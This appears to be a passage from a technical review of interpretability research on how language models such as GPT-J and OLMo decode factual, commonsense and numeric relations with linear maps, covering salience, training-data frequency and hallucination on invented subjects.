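The contrastive lens predicts faithfulness in all seven models, but the correlation is weakest in GPT-J, where researchers first found the failures. The simpler logit lens predicts faithfulness better in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. This casts doubt on the entity lens as the right way to measure salience, but it doesn't refute the salience explanation, because the logit lens also reads the subject's state without using the relation. The logit lens isn't a reliable substitute either, since its correlation with faithfulness ranges from −0.20 to 0.79.

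The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, it was only 0.34 with the sentence used for OLMo-3-7B, and other wordings gave values from 0.24 to 0.73. Rohweder and colleagues settled on the original sentence with a line break in front, which gives the 0.66 in the table. They added the line break to move the name away from the first position of the text, where hidden states had unusually large values. They used the same fix for GPT-J, Pythia and Qwen3.8. However, they looked for it after seeing a low correlation, so the figure for Qwen3 8B should be given less weight than the one for OLMo-3-7B.

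The weakest evidence comes from individual facts. If salience makes a relation decodable, it should also matter within a relation. For example, the map for chief executives should work best for companies that strongly evoke their chief executive. Rohweder and colleagues correlated the answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the map's output across the subjects of each relation. The median correlation was only 0.235, and individual relations ranged from −0.401 to 0.664. They attribute the low correlations to names that the model takes for something else and to objects that share a first token. These problems could explain the three lowest correlations (university, occupation and instrument), but half of all relations fall below 0.235. Salience probably varies less within a relation than between relations, which would lower any such correlation. Even so, the correlation would probably be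 stronger if salience were the main cause. Some other factor, such as how often the objects occur in the training text, may raise both salience and faithfulness.

Some correlation is also to be expected because the lens and the map are computed in similar ways. Both multiply the subject's hidden state by an average Jacobian taken at similar subjects. The main differences are that they use different prompts and that the lens omits the anchor. If the Jacobian hardly depends on the prompt, the lens nearly reproduces the map's subject term, so its success at predicting the map is less surprising.

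### Swapping the parts of a map

Swaps between the maps for capitals and largest cities show how far the subject term depends on the relation. None of the 22 countries has its largest city as its capital, so the answer shows which relation prevailed. Rohweder and colleagues made the same swap between the maps for position and sport, using 24 athletes. The table gives the number of correct answers.

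| Subject term combined with the relation's anchor | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| From the other relation in the pair | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| From the noncontrastive entity lens | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| None (anchor alone) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| From the lens, but for a different subject | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

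The 12 capitals found with the subject term for largest cities include 11 of the 12 that the original map gets right. Even a subject term computed from a prompt about currencies gives 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, so the subject term seems to carry general associations with the country. The anchor can select quite finely, because the two anchors separate a capital from another large city in the same country.

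The lens replaces the subject term well for athletes and poorly for countries. In 500 repetitions with anchors computed from other reference subjects, the lens gave an average of 5 capitals, while the original map gave nearly 11. The prompt therefore affects the Jacobian, and the similarity between lens and map can't explain the whole correlation.

Apart from the final normalization, the decoder head adds up the contributions of the two parts. Suppose, using invented scores, that Australia's subject term gives Sydney 4 points, Canberra 3 and Paris 0, and the capital anchor gives Canberra and Paris 3 points each and Sydney 0. Canberra wins with 6 points, ahead of Sydney with 4 and Paris with 3. Although Sydney is more strongly associated with Australia, Canberra is the only token that is both clearly Australian and clearly a capital.

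This doesn't work for a father's name, because being a father isn't a property of the name "Moshe" in the way that being a capital is a property of "Canberra". The anchor can favor men's first names, and probably favors common ones. If it gives "John" 3 points and "Moshe" 1, the subject term has to give "Moshe" over 2 points more than "John" for the map to return "Moshe". The lens suggests that people's hidden states rarely favor their father's name that strongly. When they don't, the map returns a common name.

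Rohweder and colleagues point out that the father and mother relations would be the strictest test of this account. The two relations share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, so the anchors could not separate them by the kind of answer. But the maps for these relations almost never give the right parent, so a swap would have almost no correct answers to preserve.

### Maps that pick out shared properties

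*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reaches a similar view from its tests of maps on other relations' subjects, which it extended to 79 relations by adding some that overlap in meaning. Several groups of interchangeable maps emerged in GPT-J, and the same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B:

- Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a characteristic or a university degree all scored about 0.65 on one another's subjects. The map for occupations even did better on characteristics than the map built for characteristics.
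- Maps whose answer is a country, such as the country of a landmark, worked on one another's subjects, and so did maps for different kinds of antonym.
- The maps for the inside and outside color of fruit scored only about 0.3, but did about as well on each other's subjects as on their own.
- Maps for relations such as a theorem and the mathematician it is named after also formed a group. Their subjects often contain the answer, so copying is enough.

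Scores were zero between groups with no common property. The paper concludes that a linear map extracts a coarse property, such as gender or country, and does not encode a specific relation between subject and object.

The evidence for the country group is more convincing than the evidence for gender, because with only two possible genders, always giving the same answer could come close to 0.65. Some expected groups also didn't appear. The maps for relations about age, such as an animal and its young, didn't work on one another at all, and the gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for names of actors, authors and others. Even when two relations share a property in the dictionary sense, a map for one evidently works on the other only if the model's vectors represent that property in the same way for both kinds of subject.

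The maps are also highly compressible. The 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers when stored separately, but a joint model with fewer than a million reproduced the facts better than separate maps from the Jacobian method. This fits the idea of a common stock of properties, though the original 47 relations overlap so little in meaning that shared properties can't be the only reason. The joint model could also produce maps for relations it had not been trained on, but for relations outside arithmetic, this worked only when the training set included a very similar relation.

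A map that extracts a property can work for relations with a high k, because many subjects share each value. Thousands of landmarks are in France, and their hidden states can all share a component that one matrix turns into "France". When k is 1, each value belongs to a single subject. A map can still succeed if a few coarse properties together single out the object, as "Australian" and "capital" single out Canberra, or if the object is a regular variation on the subject, as with past tenses. But a person's nationality, period and surname only narrow down the father's name and don't determine it.

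The capital map's errors look like those of a property extractor. It produced "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and "Geneva" for Switzerland. These cities have the right associations but are not the capitals of those countries. For others, such as Kazakhstan and Vietnam, it repeated the country's name. Most of these errors involve countries that appear less often in text, whose links to their capitals may be weaker.

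*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* found that full models make comparable mistakes, based on tests of four instruction-tuned models. Asked which company developed a camera part called the iISO flash shoe, one answered "Nike", a real company but the wrong one. Asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one invented a "Salomon Menuhin", combining the right surname with a wrong first name. Wrong answers were more often plausible for relations with a better linear fit, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82. This is partly because the scoring counts a nonexistent person as implausible, and a model can invent a person much more easily than a country.

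A second experiment avoids this problem. It measured how often the same models answered questions about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations, instead of saying they didn't know. They answered more often when the relation had a better linear fit, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. In one such answer, a model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. A map that extracts coarse properties would behave in much the same way, since it can suggest a country for anything that sounds like a landmark but has no comparable basis for naming an invented person's father. According to the paper, these are correlations and do not show that the models use such a map when they answer.

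The same account may explain why edits through the inverted map usually fail for parents and chief executives. If the matrix captures only coarse properties of a father's name, an edit based on it can make the subject's hidden state resemble that of someone from another country or period, but it can't link the subject to a particular man.

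## Are commonsense and gradable attributes harder than grammar?

Inflection is the easiest kind of relation to decode linearly, and a matrix without the added constant is nearly enough. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* compares the full affine map with the matrix alone, Ws, on relations from the BATS word pairs. The table gives average faithfulness in GPT-J.

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
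|---|---|---|
| 14 relations of inflection and word formation | 90% | 95% |
| Relations of meaning and encyclopedic facts | 40% | 61% |

The study builds each map from eight word pairs and tests it on other pairs that the model answers correctly, which is nearly all of them. It takes the best result from layers 3 to 9 for each relation, so all four figures are slightly too high.

The matrix does more than attach a regular ending. For "child" and "woman" its top tokens are "children" and "women", and for "borrow" its top three are "borrower", "lender" and "debtor". But it doesn't always produce the whole word. In a count at a single layer, the top token was the full plural for all 42 nouns. For the 48 adjectives that take "-ness", it was the full noun in only 7 cases and just a stem in another 35. When GPT-J writes such a noun as a stem plus an ending, a map that copies the start of the adjective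 is scored as correct.

Prefixes are an exception, because the constant helps them more than it helps most other grammatical relations. This is probably because their answers tend to start with the same token. The words with "un-" have only 7 different first tokens and those with "over-" only 4, compared with 47 for plurals. A constant can supply a token that most answers share, but not 47 different ones. How much the constant helps a relation may therefore depend less on whether the relation is grammatical than on what its answers have in common.

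The gap between matrices and affine maps is also wider outside English. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Llama-7b's matrices scored 56% and its affine maps 68%.

### Do the colours of things come from the constant?

The same test in Llama-7b included the relation between things and their colours. The matrix alone scored 19% and the affine map 70%. Adding the constant to the subject's hidden state without the matrix (s + b) scored 45%. The paper concludes that the map for colours works mainly by addition.

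The subject's state is still part of the sum, however, so the 45% doesn't come from the constant alone. If the state for "grass" already favours "green" over other colours, adding a vector that favours colours in general could be enough to produce "green". A constant alone gives every subject the same answer, so its score can't exceed the share of the most common answer. For example, if a model answered "white" for 20% of things and a map scored 70%, at least 50 points of that score would come from the map's subject term.

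The matrix's low score doesn't show that it lacks information about colour either. Without the constant, "green" has to score higher than every other word that grass evokes, such as "lawn", not just other colours. As with capitals, the constant raises the scores of the whole category, and the subject term distinguishes between its members.

A constant can therefore make up most of a map's shift from subject to answer while the map still distinguishes between subjects. When the study projected the states for animals and their young onto a plane, the constant accounted for most of the distance from subject to answer. It moved all the outputs to the right region, and the matrix mainly arranged them in a pattern like that of the true answers. Their arrangement within the region determines which answer each subject gets.

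The split between multiplying and adding is also less clean than it looks. Let s̄ be the average hidden state of a relation's subjects. Then

Ws = Ws̄ + W(s − s̄)

The first part is the same for every subject, so the matrix contributes a constant even without b. For inflection, this constant may already favour the right kind of word, which would make b almost redundant. The 90% result therefore shows that inflection can do without b, but not that it works by multiplication alone. The claim that inflection doesn't work by addition alone is better supported, since adding a constant to the subject's state without a matrix failed to reproduce it.

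### Commonsense relations don't fail as a group

GPT-J's faithfulness averages 0.64 over the eight commonsense relations in the 47-relation dataset, compared with 0.48 for factual relations and 0.78 for linguistic ones. Within the linguistic group, the grammatical relations (comparatives, superlatives and past tenses) average 0.95. The other linguistic relations do no better on average than the commonsense ones, with antonyms at 0.69 and the first and last letters of words at 0.58 and 0.57.

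The table sorts the commonsense relations by faithfulness, as measured by Hernandez and colleagues. The number of test subjects is the average number of subjects for which GPT-J answers correctly, excluding those used to build the map.

| Relation | Distinct objects | Subjects per object | Test subjects | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance's phase | 3 | 16.7 | 30 | 0.87 | 97% |
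| Object's superclass | 10 | 7.6 | 53 | 0.85 | 93% |
| Fruit's outside colour | 9 | 3.3 | 12 | 0.78 | 83% |
| Fruit's inside colour | 6 | 6.0 | 10 | 0.65 | 93% |
| Word's sentiment | 3 | 20.0 | 47 | 0.63 | 93% |
| Work location | 24 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.55 | 94% |
| Type of person for a task | 32 | 1.0 | 18 | 0.49 | 77% |
| Task done by tool | 51 | 1.0 | 31 | 0.29 | 76% |

The three relations with the most distinct objects have the three lowest faithfulness scores. Across all eight relations, the rank correlation between the number of objects and faithfulness is about −0.72. Eight relations are too few to establish much, but the pattern resembles the one for relations about named entities.

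Some relations also have more fixed answers than others. Water is liquid and iron is solid at room temperature, and few people would dispute that a dog is an animal. But several tools can do the same job, and many kinds of people suit the same task, so near-ties between reasonable answers may lower the scores for these two relations.

The relations here with few possible answers mostly also have a fixed answer for each subject, so it is hard to tell which property matters. Fruit colour could separate the two explanations, because there are few colours but a fruit often has more than one. It scores fairly well, which suggests that having few possible answers matters, but each run tests only about ten to twelve fruits. Sentiment is evidence against this, because it has only three possible answers but scores well below the phase of a substance, which also has three.

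*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports much lower scores for the two fruit colours, about 0.3 each. However, it scores the map against the colour listed in the dataset, and GPT-J itself gives the listed outside colour for only about 53% of the fruits not used as examples and the listed inside colour for 36%. A map that matched GPT-J on all of those fruits would score no higher than these percentages.

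About three-quarters of edits still succeed for the two worst commonsense relations, so their matrices probably capture something the network uses. It is unclear whether newer models do better, because Rohweder and colleagues tested only relations whose subjects are named entities. Their neutral prompt, "X is known for", makes little sense when X is a task or an adjective.

### Gradable attributes are almost untested

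A gradable attribute is a property that comes in degrees, such as size, age or temperature. Hernandez and colleagues list numerical and physical relations among those they haven't explored. Gradable antonyms, such as hot and cold, were dropped from the morphology study, along with comparatives, because of preprocessing problems.

The relations closest to gradable attributes mostly test something else. GPT-J's map turns "big" into "bigger" almost perfectly, but this only changes the word's form. The antonym relation requires an adjective's opposite, not a measure of how hot or large something is. Presidents' birth and election years are numeric attributes, but GPT-J's maps were tested on only about ten presidents, and the way tokenizers split years is a separate problem.

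Two relations divide a scale into a few labels. Sentiment has three possible answers and scores 0.63, and the typical age of people in an occupation has two and scores 0.68. Edits succeed in 93% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A simple model shows how a map could find the right scale and still give the wrong label. Suppose the hidden state contains a temperature x, from −1 for the coldest things to 1 for the hottest. After an affine map, each word's score is a straight line in x:

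cold: −βx

warm: c

hot: βx

With β = 1 and c = 0.5, "warm" wins between −0.5 and 0.5, and the other two words win at the ends. If c is 0 or less, "warm" never wins outright, and if c is above 1, it always wins. Doubling β to 2 halves the range in which "warm" wins. The direction is the same in every case, but the constant c and the slope factor β determine where the winning word changes.

An edit that pushes far enough along this direction will make the network output "hot" even if the map puts the boundaries in the wrong places. That would fit the high causality and middling faithfulness of sentiment and age. It would also mean that the map's mistakes fall mainly on borderline cases, such as mildly positive words, but nobody seems to have checked this.

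### Ordering people by birth year

The best evidence on numeric attributes comes from Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They studied birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude, mainly in Llama-2-13B. For each property, they asked the model about roughly 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the hidden state at the end of the name and the number the model gave, whether or not it was correct. They then used partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions along which the hidden states vary most closely with the answers.

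With only seven directions, the regression explained 91% of the variation in birth years (R² = 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The best R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the numbers among the subjects, they found no such directions.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they pushed the hidden states of 100 new subjects along them in 80 steps and asked the question again. The edits covered five layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name. The model correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902, but edits along one direction moved its answer from 1880 to 2012, with intermediate answers including 1929, 1957 and 1968. Averaged over subjects, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation,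 but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

Here too, the attributes that are hardest to read from the hidden state are not always the hardest to edit. Elevation is the hardest of the six to read but among the easiest to change, while population is easier to read than elevation but harder to change.

The answers also change in jumps. The model gives the German town of Zittau a population of 40,000. One small step up the direction raises this to 10 million, and later steps lead to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which have roughly been the populations of China and the world. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenization and the frequency of certain numbers in the training text may cause such jumps. They conclude that the direction is monotonic (the answers are in the right order) but not linear.

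The directions aren't specific to one attribute. Pushing along the direction for birth year also shifts the death year that the model gives, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since people born later tend to die later. But side effects on other properties averaged 0.58 in Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.85 for the intended effects, and the gap was smaller in Llama-2-7B, at 0.53 and 0.65. Some of these directions may therefore encode something like "a larger number", with what the number measures depending on the question.

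A direction that orders people well by birth year can still be of little use for predicting the exact year. With an R² of 0.91, the typical error is 30% of the standard deviation in birth years. If the standard deviation were 50 years, the typical error would be 15 years. Assuming normally distributed errors, the prediction would hit the exact year less than 3% of the time and the right decade about a quarter of the time. Measured by faithfulness, this would be one of the worst failures, even though the predictions would put most people in roughly the right order.

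### Number lines inside language models

Several recent studies examine how models represent numbers themselves, rather than the attributes of people and places. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues projected the hidden states for numbers onto a single line in nine models. The line is compressed, with large numbers closer together than small ones. Across models, less compression correlated with more accurate number comparisons and with a larger share of large numbers in the training text.

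*NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the numbers 1 to 100 in the language models inside several vision-language systems. In the better-performing group, the numbers were nearly in order along the main direction (rank correlation of 0.92), and a logarithmic scale fitted their spacing better than a linear one (R² of 0.95 against 0.73). In the weaker group, the rank correlation was 0.64.

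A logarithmic scale preserves order but makes large numbers hard to tell apart. The step from 99 to 100 is about a tenth as long as the step from 9 to 10. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) points out that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, which is why linear probes can succeed on it and why earlier studies disagreed about its shape.

Comparing two numbers requires only their order. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) provides causal evidence that Qwen uses a linear representation to decide which number is larger, even though the numbers' hidden states lie on a curved surface.

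For numeric attributes, the evidence supports directions that order things by degree, but not yet an affine map that returns the right word or number for each subject. For gradable words such as "warm", there is hardly any evidence on either.

The exception is arithmetic, where linear maps for relations such as "number plus 13" gave the exact answer 96% of the time, even for relations left out of training. The maps must use something in the numbers' vectors other than a position on a logarithmic line, because adding 13 moves small numbers much further along such a line than large ones. When the researchers replaced the numbers' vectors with random ones, their compressed model couldn't even learn the training examples. One candidate is the way models represent each digit of a number separately, on a circle, which Levy and Geva found in 2025. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*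 describes their finding as a serious challenge to the idea of a single number line. On a circle, addition becomes a rotation, which a matrix can carry out exactly, as Paccanaro and Hinton's program did with the digits 0 to 9.

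## Are facts about rare entities harder to decode linearly?

A language model learns a fact more reliably if the training text repeats it often, so rarity may explain why some relations resist linear decoding. Rarity can mean several things. A relation's subjects and objects may seldom appear together in text, which is probably true of most people and their fathers. A single subject, such as Palau among countries, may be obscure even if the relation can be decoded well overall. Or the model may have learned nothing about the subject at all.

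### Relations whose pairs rarely appear together

Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appear together in the training data of GPT-J and two early OLMo models. The relations included 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. A fact's count went up by one whenever its subject and object appeared in the same stretch of text, even if the text didn't state the fact. For example, a report on a football match between France and Italy in Paris would add to the count for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Earlier research had found these counts to be a fairly accurate substitute for counting statements of a fact.

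OLMo's developers provide tools that recreate the exact training batches, so the team could count how often two names appeared in the same training sequence. Searching about two trillion tokens took 900 processors roughly a day. GPT-J has no such record, so the team instead counted how often two names appeared in the same document in its training dataset, the Pile. This slightly overstates the counts, because two names can appear in one long document but never in the same training sequence. When the team checked both methods on OLMo, the counts agreed closely.

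The average count of a relation's subject-object pairs correlated at 0.82 with causality, the share of edits through the inverted map that succeed. The correlation was 0.66 for subject counts and 0.59 for object counts. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality exceeds 0.9, and they looked for the pair count above which relations reach this level on average.

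| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences per pair needed for an average causality above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The smallest model needs by far the most exposure, but Merullo and colleagues note that three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

A star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training data, far below the threshold. OLMo-7B still names the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few solved examples, but only 44% of edits succeed. A model can evidently learn a fact from few mentions without representing the relation in a way that one linear map captures.

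The final models were trained on both more text and more mentions of every pair, so their scores can't show which of the two matters. To separate them, the team repeated the measurements at eight points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Common pairs reach a given count earlier in training than rare ones. If exposure matters, relations with similar counts should have similarly good maps, regardless of when they reach those counts. The results roughly fit this prediction, since relations above the threshold very likely had a good map even at the first checkpoint. Few relations can pass the threshold that early, because a pair must appear together nearly 100,000 times in the whole dataset to reach 1,998 co-occurrences in the first 41 billion tokens.

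These results concern causality, which is often much higher than faithfulness. The main score also seems to be a lenient version of causality, because Merullo and colleagues list a separate "hard" version that requires the new object to become the model's top prediction. So the thresholds don't measure how much exposure it takes for a linear map to reproduce the model's answer by itself.

### A weaker link in OLMo-3

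Rohweder and colleagues compared similar counts with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B. They counted documents in the model's three published training mixes and averaged the counts over the facts in each of their 28 relations. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the counts and faithfulness were unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
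| Documents that mention the object | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Documents that mention both | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Documents that mention the subject | 0.14 | 0.484 |
| Share of the subject's documents that also mention the object | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| Share of the object's documents that also mention the subject | −0.41 | 0.028 |

Co-occurrence predicts less here than in the earlier study, and object frequency now predicts the most. The two studies differ in almost every respect, including the model, the measure of success and the type of correlation, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Co-occurrence here is also counted over whole documents, a looser unit than the training sequences used earlier. The 28 relations include the typical religion, birthplace and gender of a first name, which Merullo and colleagues left out. Co-occurrence is a poor measure of exposure for such relations. For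 example, texts about a person called Mary seldom contain the word that the dataset lists as her gender.

The order of the first two rows is uncertain too. With 28 relations, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 0.7 for co-occurrence and 0.2 to 0.8 for object frequency. Even for subject frequency, the data are compatible with a moderate effect of up to about 0.5. Rohweder and colleagues tested ten measures without adjusting the p-values for the number of tests. With a strict adjustment, the result for object frequency in the table above would still be statistically significant, but the one for co-occurrence wouldn't.

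The negative correlation in the last row looks odd at first, since a closer link between subject and object ought to help. But a little-known father appears mostly in documents about his child, so the share is high. France appears in countless documents that mention none of its landmarks, so for landmarks and their countries the share is low. For any pair that co-occurs, the two shares have a fixed ratio:

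P(object | subject) / P(subject | object) = object's count / subject's count

The negative sign may therefore only repeat that maps do well when the objects are much more common than the subjects.

Object frequency is also hard to separate from the size of the range, meaning the number of distinct objects a relation has. The most frequent objects are things like countries, languages and sports, and relations that lead to them have few possible objects. A relation with 968 different fathers has to include many rare names. The number of distinct objects (−0.69) predicts faithfulness better than any of the frequency counts, and Rohweder and colleagues don't report what the counts would add with range size held constant.

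Merullo and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they tried to predict counts from the quality of the maps. For relations left out of the fitting, they predicted the object's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their predictions of co-occurrence were barely better than always guessing the average. So a relation's co-occurrence count may help to predict whether it has a good map, but knowing that the map is good is little help in estimating how often a particular pair appeared together.

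### Obscure countries in a relation that works

The capital and father relations differ in the kind of answer and the number of possible answers, as well as in frequency in text. Comparing well-known and obscure countries within one relation avoids these other differences. Rohweder and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. They took nine from the 47-relation dataset and added 13 that they describe as rarer in text. OLMo-3-7B answers correctly for all 22.

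| Countries | Capitals the map gets right | Largest cities the map gets right |
|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Added, rarer in text | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

On the added countries, the map makes the same mistakes described earlier, where it outputs a famous associated city or repeats the country's name. It also sometimes outputs a meaningless fragment. The first two errors are consistent with a hidden state that encodes the country in general but its capital only weakly.

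This experiment is small. If both groups were equally easy to decode, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten for each relation. The two relations also share the same countries, so they aren't independent evidence. Rohweder and colleagues are suitably cautious in describing the result as consistent with linear structure weakening for rarer entities.

One alternative explanation is that a linear approximation computed from famous countries doesn't fit obscure ones. This is unlikely, because the map for each country used the other 21 as references, and most were from the obscure group. Tokenization is harder to rule out, because the names of little-known cities are more likely to split into several tokens, and the first token may mean very little, like the "N" of Ngerulmud.

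The selection of countries may also hide part of the effect. Rohweder and colleagues started with 22 additional countries and dropped nine because the model gave the same city as both the capital and the largest city. For eight of them, including Ecuador and the Philippines, it named the capital when asked for the largest city. All nine countries from the dataset passed this check. The 13 obscure countries in the test are therefore the ones the model answers best on. These results are consistent with the linear map failing before the model does as countries become more obscure.

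A low score for a little-known person could also occur because the name evokes a different entity, as when the actor's name evoked a law firm, rather than because the link between subject and object is weak.

### Subjects that don't exist

The extreme case is a subject the model can't know anything about. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tests this case with SyntHal, which uses 3,000 made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. The researchers built the names by combining parts from fixed lists, which produced companies like "Dalete Systems" and stars like "Bolo-03459". They searched Wikipedia and Wikidata and found a possible real counterpart for only 5 of the subjects, all of them superheroes.

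The right response to such a question is to decline, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the responses as answers or refusals, and it agreed with the researchers on all 200 they checked by hand. The researchers then correlated each relation's hallucination rate with Δcos, the gain in cosine similarity from a linear map fitted to real subjects. They instructed the models to reply with a single short phrase in the main experiment and omitted that instruction in a second run.

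| Model | Invented answers | Correlation with Δcos | Invented answers without the instruction | Correlation without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 0.66 | 38% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.58 | 0.1% | too few answers |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 0.84 | 27% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 0.60 | 27% | 0.66 |

In two larger Mistral models, too, relations that were more linear tended to draw more invented answers, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion. The overall share of invented answers depends heavily on the prompt. When instructed to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, the models answered at most 4% of the questions.

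The paper proposes a mechanism similar to the earlier account of maps that extract coarse properties. For a linear relation, the model can apply much the same operation to any subject, and the output doesn't show whether it is based on a stored fact. For a less linear relation, the model needs information about the individual subject and is more likely to decline to answer when it has none.

The researchers acknowledge that the correlations don't establish this mechanism. They fitted the maps to real subjects and never applied them to the invented ones, so we don't know whether the maps would give the same answers as the models for those. How often a relation appears in the training text may also be a cause, but they couldn't measure it.

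Another possible explanation is that some relations have few possible answers. A model can guess a continent more readily than a stranger's father, whatever operation it uses. The researchers tested this with several statistics about the objects listed in the dataset, and Δcos remained a significant predictor alongside most of them. The exception was the effective number of objects, which is lower when a few objects account for most of the facts. Together with differences between the models, this number explained 61% of the variation in invented answers. Adding Δcos raised the figure to 65%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.09). Most of what linearity predicts here could therefore also be explained by how many answers a relation has.

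If the test set isn't limited to facts the model gets right, subjects the model doesn't know can raise or lower faithfulness. A linear map easily matches the model's answer when the model falls back on a default country, but rarely when it invents a name.

### Does frequency cause linearity?

The training text exists before the model does, so a linear representation can't be the reason that a pair is common. But the kind of relation could affect both frequency and linearity. There are few countries, much is written about them, and their capitals and languages are among the first things people mention. There are far more people, most of whom are rarely written about, and their fathers are usually not among the first things mentioned.

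The training checkpoints are the best evidence that frequency itself matters, because they show the same relation as exposure grows. However, the model also improves in other ways during training. Comparing relations at equal counts avoids this problem but brings back the differences between relations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of exposure.

Frequency might also affect linearity through salience, which is how readily a subject's state evokes the object. Training on many texts about France that mention "Paris" would strengthen the link between the two, and a strong link would let the map produce the answer. If so, the share of the subject's documents that mention the object should predict faithfulness better than the raw number of joint mentions. In OLMo-3-7B, the two predict it about equally well (0.45 and 0.46), though the share reaches 0.55 if one sums the counts over the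 whole relation before dividing. The entity lens, which measures salience in the model itself, reaches 0.74. These results are consistent with frequency raising salience and salience raising linearity, but nobody has reported whether frequency still predicts anything once salience is held constant.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides some evidence that frequency is not a complete explanation. They measured how well a linear classifier could pick out a relation's answer from the subject's hidden state. Then they replaced the answers with arbitrary labels and trained the model on some of the new pairs. For example, every place in Europe might get the label "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can label Munich correctly only by using information it already has about continents.

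Across 70 relations in each of 11 models, the classifier's accuracy before this training correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with success on new subjects. The correlation barely changed (0.85 to 0.91) after controlling for how often the subjects occur in a large training corpus. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after also controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation and the numbers of answers and subjects. How often a relation's subjects occur therefore doesn't fully explain why the relation is easy to read linearly and useful for learning something new.

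However, Mehri and Schütze controlled only for subject frequency, which was the weakest of the simple counts in OLMo-3-7B, and not for co-occurrence or object frequency. They also required at least five answers per relation, each with at least five subjects. This excludes capitals, parents and chief executives, so the result doesn't cover relations in which nearly every answer is unique.

Theory suggests that linear structure can arise even when no fact is more common than another. In the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, it comes from packing many facts about a subject into one vector. They also trained linear probes on five language models, using only facts that each model knew, and could decode answers linearly in all five. The signal was much weaker in the input embeddings than in the middle and late layers. Frequency may therefore affect how strongly the enriched state encodes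 a fact without being the source of the linear form. But the theory concerns a one-layer network, and the probe results don't show how the signal varies with frequency.

A direct test would train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often chosen pairs appear together. *LMEnt* (2025) provides some of the tools, including pretrained models and a training corpus that marks every mention of an entity. Researchers can use it to find passages about a person that don't give the full name, which simple name counts miss. According to Rohweder and colleagues, work with these models has shown that co-occurrence predicts, but doesn't fully explain, which facts a model learns. Nobody seems to have used the models yet to test whether more mentions make a relation more linear.

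## Does a failed map mean that the model computes the answer nonlinearly?

GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. They conclude that the model must decode these names in some more complicated, nonlinear way, and they interpret the low score for the task done by a tool similarly. They may be right about chief executives, but a low score isn't enough to show it. Other things could produce the same result:

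- A good affine map exists, but the method estimates it badly.
- The computation is nearly linear around each company but follows a different map from one company to the next.
- The hidden state that the map starts from doesn't contain the answer, and the network gets it from another token or looks it up in later layers.

### Why the average tangent understates change

A tangent to the network's function F always matches F at the subject where it is taken. For example, a tangent taken at the hidden state for Microsoft gives the right chief executive for Microsoft, however nonlinear the network is. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance (local linearity), but a relation has a good map only if roughly the same tangent works for all its subjects (global linearity).

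The comparison that led Hernandez and colleagues to the slope factor is a test of this. Adding up the true Jacobian at every point along a straight line from one subject's state, s₁, to another's, s₂, gives exactly the real change in the output. They divided the size of this change by what the averaged Jacobian W predicts in the same direction:

ratio = ‖F(s₂) − F(s₁)‖ / [u · W(s₂ − s₁)]

Here u is the unit vector in the direction of the real change. If F were exactly affine, the ratio would be 1 for every pair.

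| Relation | Real change divided by predicted change | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 2.5 ± 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Object's superclass | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Capital | 4.2 ± 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Name's birthplace | 4.3 ± 1.0 | 0.92 |

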